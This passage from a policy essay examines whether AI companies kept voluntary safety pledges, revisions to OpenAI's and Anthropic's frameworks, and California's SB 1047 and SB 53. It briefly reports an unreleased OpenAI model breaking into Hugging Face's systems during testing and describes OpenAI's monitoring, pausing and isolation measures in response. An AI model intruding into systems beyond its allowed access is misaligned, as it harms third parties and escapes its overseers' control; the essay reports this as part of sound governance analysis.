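Seoul's central promise, to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025, was easier to check. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed. Naver published one later in 2024, and Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and G42 followed in the weeks around the summit. xAI produced only a draft in time, and took about six months to release the revised version it had said would follow within three.

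The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 of the 20 signatories as having published frameworks, ten months after the deadline. Ten of the 12 were among the 16 original signatories, and the other two, Magic and Nvidia, joined in February 2025. The eight missing companies are the original signatories IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, plus MiniMax and 01.ai, which also joined in February 2025. Some of them may have published documents that METR did not count as frameworks, so the list does not prove that all eight broke the promise.

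Publishing a framework was also only part of the promise, since it had to include risk thresholds and a plan for holding a model back. METR recorded which frameworks contain which elements:

- Eight of the 16 original signatories had both capability thresholds and conditions for halting a release: Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.
- Six of those eight also had conditions for halting development. Amazon and xAI did not.
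- Naver had conditions for halting a release but no capability thresholds.
- Cohere had neither. Its framework deals with malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code.

On a strict reading, six of the 16 companies had published what they promised at Seoul. Even that count is lenient for some of them, because METR checked whether each element was present and did not grade its quality. Meta's framework, for example, bases its thresholds on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival has already released a model with the same abilities, Meta could plausibly argue that its own model adds nothing unique. OpenAI avoided this problem for biological and chemical weapons by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's release does not change the baseline. xAI's framework commits the company to very little, because it describes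 thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize".

### Access for British testers

Another dispute concerned a promise made before the Seoul summit. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers and several governments agreed that governments should help test new models before and after release. The British government had just created an AI Safety Institute to do such testing.

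In April 2024, Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not given the UK's AI Safety Institute access to their new models before release, and that Google DeepMind had come closest to giving access. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that companies could not jump through hoops in every country and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to implement.

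It is hard to call any company's conduct a clear breach of the Bletchley agreement, because the agreement left open which models the institute would see, how early, and with what kind of access. But the British government had presented it as an agreement on testing before release, and for most of the companies that testing was not happening. That soon changed for two of them. Anthropic gave the institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it in June 2024, and the British and American institutes both tested OpenAI's o1 before its full release that December. Wang and colleagues gave only these two companies the point for sharing information with government, because both had agreements that let the American institute examine their models directly.

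### OpenAI rewrites its framework

A company that has published a safety framework can keep its promise by following the rules or by changing them. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, published on 15 April 2025, announced the first major revision of the rules OpenAI had when it signed the Seoul commitments.

The revision replaced four risk grades with two thresholds. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI had to have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. A model with "Critical" capability could open up entirely new routes, and also needed safeguards during development. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, to be handled through other policies. It moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of research topics, which it thought could pose severe risks but did not yet meet its criteria for full tracking. OpenAI had promised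 the White House that it would give "significant attention" to areas including radiological risk. It can still do so by researching the risk, but the framework no longer set a threshold for it.

The most disputed change concerned competitors. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI said it might adjust its own requirements. It attached four conditions:

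1. It would first confirm rigorously that the risk landscape had changed.
2. It would publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
3. It would assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. It would keep its safeguards "at a level more protective" than its rival's.

The reasoning is that if one dangerous system is already available, a second may add little danger, and a company that holds back loses business without making anyone safer. The conditions are real limits, and the second would let outsiders see the change. But OpenAI would judge whether it had met the other three, and the fourth requires little when the rival has almost no safeguards. The Seoul promise to hold back a model makes no exception for competitors' actions.

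OpenAI also kept the final decision on safeguards for itself. Under its *Preparedness Framework v2*, a group of internal safety leaders recommends what safeguards a model needs, company leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. One critic noted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the framework did not yet specify how the company would respond to a Critical model.

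#### The first Critical model

That gap became important in the summer of 2026. An unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during testing. Separately, OpenAI found early evidence that another model in development, Astra, might be Critical for cybersecurity. Its response, which it described in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), went well beyond the 2025 text:

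- It paused reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy.
- It kept its largest planned run of such training on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones.
- It required automated monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools, on models above a set level of ability. If staff could not show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false, they were expected to pause the activity.
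- It isolated risky work more strictly from the internet and from its own networks.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring took roughly 20% of the computing power needed to run the models being monitored, which is a lot for a company to devote to safety when no law specifically requires it. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first Critical model and needed stronger safeguards.

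The same events showed gaps in the earlier rules. OpenAI was not monitoring the model when it broke into Hugging Face. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, so underestimating a model could leave it unmonitored. The company said it would revise the framework again. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that most of the document still dated from 2023, despite the 2025 revision.

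### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's policy had been the model for the Seoul promise, so its revisions are the best test of whether such a promise lasts. The company has been unusually open about them. In October 2024, Anthropic published a review of its first year that listed several instances in which it had not fully followed the policy. One set of evaluations was three days late. Some tests had not used basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, such as prompting it to reason step by step. Omitting these techniques can make a model look less dangerous than it is. Anthropic judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk at most. One of the two lessons it drew was that the policy needed more flexibility, and it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six.

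Anthropic loosened two of its promises in 2025. In March, it dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May, it narrowed the security standard for the third level, which no longer covered sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with the skill to steal a model. That same month, it put the third level's safeguards into effect for the first time.

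Anthropic defended the second change by arguing that the main danger at that level was large numbers of ordinary users getting past a model's safeguards, and that theft of the model by one of the few employees capable of it would add little to that danger. This may well be right, but the timing was awkward, because the company relaxed the standard just as it had to start meeting it.

These changes left the central promise intact. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI, called the new version the policy's most significant update so far.

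#### Anthropic's reasons

The first of Anthropic's three main reasons for the rewrite was that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished.

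The second was that federal policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth, whereas Anthropic had hoped that governments would act as models crossed dangerous thresholds.

The third was that the safeguards needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels in a way that was easy to meet, but it said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. In 2023 it had promised to write the measures for the fourth level before any of its models reached the third. In February 2026, nine months after putting the third level's safeguards into effect, it described the higher levels as "largely undefined".

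Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, also argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on with weak protections, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separated what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and said it could not commit to the second list unilaterally. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark repeated in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

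#### What remains of the promise

An appendix to the policy now lists commitments that depend on competitors. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | Delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
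| All its close competitors have strong safety measures | Match or exceed them, delaying if necessary |
| One competitor has a clearly better safeguard at a reasonable cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

If Anthropic and a careless rival were both about to finish such a model, neither promise to delay would apply, because Anthropic would have no clear lead and not all of its competitors would have strong safety measures. Anthropic gave roughly this situation as its reason for the rewrite. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the table does not cover, and since April the policy has stated that the company remains free to pause.

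Whether this broke a promise depends on what was promised. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, and it published the changes with its reasons. The Seoul text lets companies do the same. But companies also promised at Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they cannot control. That promise does not mention competitors, and Anthropic's current policy no longer guarantees that the company would keep it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reported that many outsiders who followed the matter closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all such commitments worthless.

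Semafor quoted a board member who was glad to stop "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Ulysses told his crew to tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to change course once he heard the Sirens. Critics complain that a promise to pause was useful for the same reason, and that Anthropic dropped it when the pressure to keep going grew.

#### What Anthropic added

The rewrite also added requirements for Anthropic to publish regular reports on the overall risk from its models, share the full versions with at least 200 employees, and commission a yearly outside review of whether it followed its own procedures. In some circumstances, outside experts must also review the risk reports and publish their findings. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, shows that the company has kept up the reporting.

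Anthropic also sets public safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments. One was to build an internal method that found ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. This is better evidence of effort than most of what the White House pledges produced, because Anthropic had published the goal and the target date in advance.

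These duties make Anthropic's reasoning much easier to check, and outsiders can learn more about how the company assesses danger in 2026 than they could in 2023. But a finding of high risk in a report doesn't necessarily oblige the company to stop.

### Wiener's prediction

Wiener warned in July 2024 that voluntary promises could change with a company's leadership. Within two years, the two companies that scored best on the White House pledges had both made important promises depend on what their rivals did.

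A change of leadership does not explain this well. Dario Amodei ran Anthropic both when it promised to pause and when it withdrew the promise, and Sam Altman was OpenAI's chief executive for both versions of its framework. The explanation fits Inflection better, since its co-founder Mustafa Suleyman and most of its staff left for Microsoft in March 2024. Inflection signed at Seoul two months later and is one of the six original signatories missing from METR's list, though by then it had also largely stopped competing to build the most powerful models.

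Organizational changes below the chief executive may matter more than a new chief executive. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks in July 2026, weeks before the question of Critical capability arose with Astra. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team still existed.

Competition is the better explanation, and both companies gave it themselves. It had also helped produce the promises. Anthropic counts it as a success that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its own, and Amodei has long argued that companies copy each other's safety practices to attract staff and customers. The same pressure can lead a company to make a promise that demands little at the time, then qualify it once keeping it might mean falling behind.

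Early in 2026, Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind doubted that any one company could slow down without regulation. OpenAI nevertheless slowed its own training in August, after a serious accident. In the autumn, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to employees', and Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the evaluators had begun work. On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

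A company may exercise more or less restraint than it has promised. Anthropic's pause, which covers release but not development, came nine months after the company had dropped its commitment to pause. Its policy allows it to end the pause at any time unless the company has a clear lead or all its close competitors become equally careful.

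## Arguments drawn from the pledges about cost, feasibility and consistency

Most of the evidence on whether companies kept their promises appeared after Newsom's veto. In the summer of 2024, supporters of SB 1047 argued mainly from the promises themselves. They inferred that the bill would cost companies little, that companies could do the testing it required, and that a company that had promised to test could not consistently oppose it. A voluntary promise is not a law, and this difference weakens some of these arguments much more than others.

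### Would the bill have cost companies little?

Wiener used the cost argument mainly against the prediction that companies would leave California. Spelled out, it runs like this:

1. The large developers already test and secure their models, as they promised.
2. The bill requires roughly the same work.
3. Making existing work compulsory adds little to its cost.
4. So the bill would cost the large developers little.

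Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) reached a similar conclusion in June. They called the requirements "not onerous", partly because developers said they were already doing similar risk assessments, and partly because the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. LAist's *Why Silicon Valley wants to kill this AI bill* reports that Google, by contrast, told lawmakers the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment".

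A company's promise to do the work is weak evidence that it is doing it. Wang and colleagues later found public evidence of internal red-teaming at fewer than half of the White House signatories. The companies most likely to train a covered model did better, and two of them described the burden themselves. In a letter opposing the bill, OpenAI (2024) wrote that the White House commitments had "reinforced our existing practices". In July, Anthropic (2024) reported that it had applied its safety framework to two major product launches and found this "a reasonable burden" for any company able to train a covered model. Anthropic's report is the better evidence, because the company had done the work and was then declining to support the bill.

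Anthropic was describing the cost of its own policy, though, and the second premise concerns the bill, which also required audits, a shutdown capability and customer checks that no company had promised. After the August amendments, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, commented on the whole bill in a letter to Newsom (Anthropic, 2024). He wrote that it "likely presents a feasible compliance burden", and thought the provisions Anthropic still disliked would probably be manageable if state officials were sensible about them. So at least one large developer thought it could meet the new duties, but it did not base that judgment on the pledges.

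The third premise leaves out the burden of proving compliance. A company that already tests its models would have had to record the tests so that others could repeat them, pay an auditor, and have a senior executive sign an annual statement. It would also have lost the option to stop testing. That loss does not matter while the company wants to keep testing, but it matters a great deal if a rival is about to release a better model and another month of tests would mean coming second.

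#### Costs to people who had promised nothing

Critics also expected much of the bill's cost to fall on others besides the signatories. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), a coalition of business groups told legislators on 23 August that the effects would "flow downstream" to startups, small businesses and researchers who build on large models. The pledges are not evidence against this objection, since they show only what the signatories were prepared to do at their own expense.

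Whether those groups would have borne the costs depends largely on whether developers would have stopped publishing model weights. The AI Alliance, a coalition that includes the signatories Meta and IBM, objected that companies have little or no control over a model once someone else has downloaded it, Bloomberg Law reported. The White House pledges had placed no burden on open developers in this respect, whereas SB 1047 would have made them consider what others might do to a published model. Moving from the 2023 pledges to the bill would therefore have been a bigger step for Meta than for OpenAI, and probably a more expensive one.

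### If companies already do it, what would the bill achieve?

One objection to the cost argument is that the bill is cheap only if companies already do everything it requires, in which case it changes nothing. Any change it might bring would come from requirements that companies don't already meet, and meeting those would not be cheap.

Wiener argued that the bill would be painless partly because companies had already promised to do the testing, but after the veto he said that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work". If they rarely work, many companies would have had to do substantial new testing to comply with the bill.

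The best reply is that a law can be useful by keeping careful companies to their current practices. LAist reported that Wiener had told legislative hearings "we don't know who will run these companies in a year or five years", or what profit pressures they would face. Anthropic and OpenAI have since loosened some of their promises, so the concern was sound. Supporters could fairly claim that the bill would have cost careful companies little at first, but by this reasoning the cost would have risen later, since the law would matter most when a company wanted to stop its safety practices.

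Rules can also fail under pressure without anyone changing them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI as a governance researcher, told CalMatters, in a story LAist carried, that in 2022 Microsoft had given a few thousand users in India early access to an OpenAI model without the approval that safety procedures required. He believed SB 1047 would have prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly. The incident came before the White House pledges, so it didn't break them, but a published promise does little to prevent this kind of lapse.

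Outside checking is a stronger answer because it has value even if no company changes its behavior. Amodei pointed out in August that nothing stopped companies from making misleading statements about their safety plans or test results. If a company is testing properly, being required to show this costs it fairly little, and the public can confirm something it could not before. Kohler and Klaus likewise thought future bills should keep what they called SB 1047's "trust but verify" approach.

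The bill would also have bound developers that had made no voluntary commitments. Amodei noted that some companies still had no safety framework and that others had been vague about theirs. For a company that did little testing, compliance could have been expensive. Supporters can argue that this cost is justified because it would make a careless company careful, but they can't also claim that it is small. A careful signatory might have gained from the bill, because it was already paying for safety work that some rivals were skipping.

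### Could companies do the testing?

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, described the science of AI safety as "still in its infancy" in a letter to Wiener dated 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She wrote that developers did not yet have the standardized evaluations needed to confirm with confidence that a model could cause a critical harm. The bill nevertheless based liability, she argued, on guidance that industry and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, had not yet produced.

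Wiener saw the Seoul commitments and a NIST draft as signs that standards were emerging. He replied four days later that the bill could keep up with the standards because it referred to best practices and official guidance instead of fixing the tests in law. He added that legislators would never pass anything if they waited for standards to become completely clear. Gandhi argued from the pledges more directly. He answered a later letter from Lofgren and other House Democrats by pointing out that many of the top labs had already agreed to do such testing.

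In the narrower dispute about guidance, Lofgren was right that final guidance was missing, since NIST had published only a draft on misuse risks, in July. But Gandhi was right that the bill would not have forced developers to follow NIST's guidance. The California Chamber of Commerce also cited the draft, as evidence that the federal government was acting and California did not need to. The Seoul commitments helped Wiener less, because most signatories had not yet written the rules they had promised there.

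#### Promising to try and meeting a standard

Gandhi's inference also assumes that companies do not promise what they cannot do. That is usually a fair assumption, but it is a poor one when the promise includes an admission that nobody quite knows how to fulfill it. The White House text included such an admission, calling safety evaluation "an open area of scientific inquiry" and adding that "more work remains to be done".

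Suppose a museum promises to investigate where its paintings came from. It can keep that promise even if the records for one painting run out in 1938 and nobody ever learns who owned it. A law that fined the museum for owning any stolen painting would require an answer the museum might be unable to find. A more moderate law would require it to investigate as thoroughly as a careful museum would, and not to buy a painting if the risk that it was stolen looked unreasonable.

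SB 1047's final text was closest to the moderate law. It required reasonable care, which is a standard for conduct, so a developer that ran the best available tests and still missed a danger would not automatically have broken it. This answers much of Lofgren's letter, but she wrote it before the August amendments, when the bill still required "reasonable assurance". A developer could more easily have struggled to meet that standard for a model that nobody knew how to evaluate.

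The amendments did not satisfy Lofgren. She and Anna Eshoo, another California Democrat in Congress, wrote to the Assembly's speaker on 19 August that the changes added flexibility and clarity, and they welcomed the new public reporting (Lofgren and Eshoo 2024). But they still called AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge" and saw too little evidence to justify such a restrictive law. After the veto, Lofgren repeated that rules on AI risk should rest on empirical data, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*.

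Part of her objection holds even against the final text. The bill prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, so a developer had to decide what its test results meant as well as run the tests. Anthropic later faced this difficulty when its biological tests gave ambiguous results. A developer in that position might do everything a careful company would and still be unsure whether it could lawfully release its model.

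Uncertainty about the tests would also have affected the Seoul promise. If the tests were too crude to support a legal duty, a signatory would need to explain how it had planned to use them to apply its own risk thresholds.

#### Feasibility according to the companies and their staff

In June, only weeks after Meta signed the voluntary safety commitments at Seoul, its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, complained to Wiener that the bill created "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist". The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* also quotes Meta as saying there were "no existing benchmarks" for the kind of safety testing the bill called for.

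A benchmark is a standard test that gives comparable scores. Meta could sincerely promise the White House that experts would test its models for dangers while denying that anyone had agreed on a passing score. The Seoul promise is harder to reconcile with Sherman's letter because it committed Meta to thresholds that someone could assess, though Meta would have set those thresholds itself. Meta's objection makes most sense as a complaint about being held to somebody else's standard before the industry had agreed on one.

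Anthropic's objection was narrower, and it carries more weight because it drew on the company's own experience. Its leaders had spent months drafting their safety framework, and the first product launch under it still "uncovered many ambiguities". Anthropic also thought it impractical to describe every pre-release test in reproducible detail before a training run that might last several months. It worried that detailed rules would lock the industry into poor methods.

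This means that the best tests were likely to keep changing, which is a reason to keep a law flexible, but it does not mean that companies could not test. Kohler and Klaus reported a similar criticism of the audits, that they would make an emerging field rigid too early, but thought independent assessment could help flexible standards develop. Amodei also argued in his August letter that companies should be pushed to invest in the science of safety testing because it was immature.

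Around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta were more confident than Lofgren. On 9 September, they published a statement supporting the bill, which said it was "feasible and appropriate" to test the most powerful models for severe harms and put reasonable safeguards in place, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* put the number of signatures at 113 and cited a count of 37 people who worked for companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta.

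This is better evidence of feasibility than a pledge, since many of these people knew what testing involved and some publicly contradicted their employers. But they were a small, self-selected group, and what they endorsed was modest. Even if a company can run a test, the result may be wrong.

### Can a signatory object to being bound?

On 22 August, the day after OpenAI announced its opposition, two former employees accused the company of inconsistency. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) wrote that developers including OpenAI had "already largely agreed" to the bill's requirements at the White House and Seoul. The main difference was that the bill would make developers show the public that they were keeping their commitments, and hold them accountable if they weren't. They argued that OpenAI's opposition raised questions about how strong those commitments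 were.

The reasoning has four premises:

1. The company promised to do something.
2. It meant the promise.
3. The bill requires the same thing.
4. A company that intends to do something anyway has no good reason to object when a law requires it.

If the company still objects, it presumably did not mean the promise. The third premise holds for much of the testing and security work but not for audits or shutdown, which the word "largely" allows for. Most of the difficulty is in the fourth premise.

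Someone who gives a tenth of her income to charity every year can oppose a law that would force her to, and her opposition doesn't show that her giving is insincere. She may distrust the officials who would decide which charities count, think the fine is too high, or fear that someone will wrongly accuse her of giving too little.

Supporters could answer that the comparison is too favorable to the companies, because their promises concerned dangers to other people, and governments routinely require precautions against those. A restaurant owner who intends to keep a clean kitchen has little reason to oppose hygiene rules as such, but might reasonably object to the inspector, the size of the fine, or a state inspection on top of a federal one. So whether a signatory was inconsistent depends on what it objected to.

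| Objection to | Example | Compatible with the pledges? |
|---|---|---|
| A duty the companies had promised | Meta on the lack of testing standards | Only with difficulty |
| A duty they had not promised | California Chamber of Commerce on shutdown and customer checks | Yes |
| The enforcer | Anthropic in July on the proposed state agency | Yes |
| The penalty or liability | Anthropic in July on large penalties without any harm | Yes |
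| The level of government | OpenAI on federal regulation | Yes |

A company's objection to SB 1047 can be consistent with its pledges and still be wrong, or be a pretext. One way to check for a pretext is to ask whether the company would have accepted the same duty from another enforcer, with a lower penalty, or in federal law.

#### OpenAI and federal law

OpenAI's letter, signed by its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, was mainly about which level of government should regulate AI. He argued that the weapons risks in the bill were matters of national security, and that states would compete with federal agencies for scarce experts. He mentioned OpenAI's White House commitments as part of the work already under way in Washington, and so used the pledges as an argument against a state law.

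Kwon also wrote that OpenAI had "signed on to" President Biden's executive order, which he said included the voluntary commitments. Companies do not sign executive orders, and OpenAI had made its commitments three months before Biden issued this one. The mistake makes the promises sound more like federal regulation than they were.

Wiener replied that the letter did not criticize "a single provision of the bill", as PYMNTS reported. He was nearly right. Kwon objected to giving enforcement and compliance duties to the Attorney General and a state board, but not to testing, security or any other specific safety measure. He endorsed Lofgren's concerns but quoted only her warnings about California's economy, not her doubts about the science. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) also reports Wiener as saying that OpenAI acknowledged the bill was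 implementable. That is an overstatement, because Kwon raised no practical obstacle to compliance but did not concede that there was none.

OpenAI had made its promises to the White House, so it could consistently prefer that the federal government enforce them. But in the letter, it did not name a federal bill that would have done so. Kwon listed three federal bills that OpenAI supported. As he described them, one would give congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute, another would widen access to research resources, and the third would teach people about AI. Saunders and Kokotajlo complained that none of the federal efforts OpenAI cited would stop a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe. They also pointed out that Congress could override California's law if it passed a better one.

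OpenAI supported some state regulation of AI. Kwon wrote that states could legislate on matters such as deepfakes and bias in hiring, and that same month OpenAI backed AB 3211, California's watermarking bill. For a developer serving the whole country, watermarking output for one state would be about as awkward as testing a model for one state. The worry about a patchwork of state laws therefore applies to AB 3211 about as much as to SB 1047, although Kwon's point about national security might distinguish them.

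Sam Altman's earlier statements support the charge of inconsistency better than the pledges do. Wiener reminded Lofgren that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had testified to the US Senate in 2023 that advanced models should be licensed. Altman was recommending a legal requirement, and one stricter than SB 1047. But because he was addressing Congress, OpenAI could reply that it had always wanted the rules to be federal. That position carried little risk of regulation for the company as long as Congress showed little sign of passing any.

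#### Anthropic's two letters

In July, Anthropic accepted that the law should require large developers to publish safety plans and let the state act against those that failed to implement their plans or lied about them. But it did not want officials to judge whether a plan was good enough before a catastrophe occurred unless the danger was imminent, and it requested amendments on that basis.

Anthropic was willing to let the state enforce its pledge but not rewrite it, and a company that meant its pledge could well take this position. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to favor such a law, because it already had a detailed framework and some of its rivals would have had to write one.

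By August, Anthropic thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though Amodei said he was not certain of this and never quite endorsed the bill. He still worried that the state could use audits and court orders to overreach. He also disagreed with OpenAI about which level of government should regulate AI. He thought national security risks might in theory be best left to the federal government, but he doubted that Congress would act in time.

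#### Google, Meta and Microsoft

Google, Meta and Microsoft sent lawmakers long letters, and LAist counted them among the bill's opponents. Google complained that the bill would make California a bad place to develop AI, an objection to the bill's total burden. This objection is consistent with Google's pledges if the burden came mostly from duties it had not promised, but would be odd if the problem were testing, which it had promised. Meta objected to the testing duty and to "unrealistic obligations" on developers of open models. The second objection is easier to reconcile with its pledges, which did not include testing modified copies.

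The bill's whistleblower protections would have made it easier to catch a company breaking its pledges. The three companies said little about them, while Anthropic asked for narrower ones. Gandhi told CalMatters that the bill's liability provisions were what frightened the industry, because "liability is alien to tech". As a sponsor of the bill he was hardly neutral, but if he was right, the companies objected mainly to the penalty.

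Not all signatories opposed the bill. Elon Musk, whose company xAI had signed the Seoul commitments, said in August that California should probably pass it, and xAI's head of legal, Rob Keele, signed the employees' statement.

### Trade associations and investors

The California Chamber of Commerce coalition used the pledges to argue against the bill, telling legislators that many of its members had signed the White House commitments because a national approach was better than a fragmented one. The eight pledges do not support that explanation. They do not mention state law or a single national standard, and the signatories intended them to last until there was regulation on the same issues.

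In its veto request of 6 September, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) weakened the coalition's case by offering to support "something similar" to the federal measures in California the following year, through an executive order or a bill. If the coalition would accept a Californian law in 2025, the level of government cannot have been its decisive objection in 2024.

Its other complaints were mostly about duties that no company had promised and about liability for what other people did with a model. It asked whether a developer that could not rule out a future critical harm could ever reasonably release a model, as if the bill demanded guarantees. A developer could, because reasonable care does not require eliminating risk, just as drivers owe reasonable care to pedestrians but are still allowed to drive.

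In a joint letter, NetChoice (2024) and seven other trade groups and think tanks challenged the duty more directly. They wrote that the bill's "fundamental problem" was that it regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. This conflicts with the pledges, because the White House signatories had accepted that developers should look for dangerous uses of their own models. But the groups themselves had made no such promise. It would be unfair to attribute every line of a trade association's letter to each of its members, although an association can be a convenient way to make an argument that a signatory would be embarrassed to make itself.

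The consistency argument has no force against investors. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) opposed the bill partly because of the liability it would create. The National Venture Capital Association asked Newsom for a veto in a letter of 12 September on behalf of hundreds of firms and the companies they fund. It also joined the Chamber's coalition (NVCA, 2024). Neither organization had made any pledge, and OpenAI's or Google's promises to the White House could not show that investors were wrong about liability or about the bill's effect on the startups they funded.

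## Laws that bind companies to their own published safety frameworks

A law can hold an AI company to an outside standard of care and let a court decide whether the company met it, or it can require the company to publish its own safety rules and penalize it for breaking them. SB 1047 would have done both by requiring companies to write and follow a safety protocol, take reasonable care, and not release models that posed an unreasonable risk. SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, kept the duty to write and follow a safety plan but dropped the outside standard.

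The difference matters most when a company's rules are weak. Suppose a developer's framework requires only one quick test of whether a model can help with biological weapons. The model passes, but after its release it turns out to give novices substantial help. Under SB 1047, a court could have asked whether a careful developer would have relied on one quick test. Under SB 53, the developer has probably broken no rule, because it followed its framework. But if the framework had promised six tests and the developer had run only five, it would have violated SB 53 even if the model was harmless.

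### The veto and the working group

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quoted Newsom's veto message at length in its September analysis of SB 53. Newsom objected mainly to the scope of SB 1047 and the evidence behind it. He wrote that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also criticized the bill for ignoring whether a system made critical decisions, used sensitive data or operated in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis", meaning evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities are developing.

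Newsom wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted", that consequences for bad actors must be "clear and enforceable", and that a California-only law might well be justified. He did not defend voluntary pledges as an alternative.

In a statement from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener called the large labs' commitments admirable, but said that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable" and that the companies now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". He also accused Newsom of faulting the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Those two criticisms are compatible if Newsom wanted a law based on how people use AI systems rather than on how large the systems are, but the law he signed a year later was not of that kind.

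After the veto, Newsom convened a working group led by Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Fei-Fei Li, who had criticized SB 1047's shutdown duty. Its final report, published on 17 June 2025, did not endorse any bill. It favored transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and independent evaluation, an approach it called "trust, but verify".

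The working group argued for disclosure by citing tobacco companies, which knew that smoking caused lung cancer and concealed it. AI companies likewise know more about their models' dangers than anyone else. That is a good reason to make them share what they know, but it leaves open what the state should do if a company discloses that its model is dangerous.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to anyone who trains a frontier model with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimated that five to eight companies met this definition.

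Each large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a largely unsupervised model, or a model evading control. The framework has to describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including:

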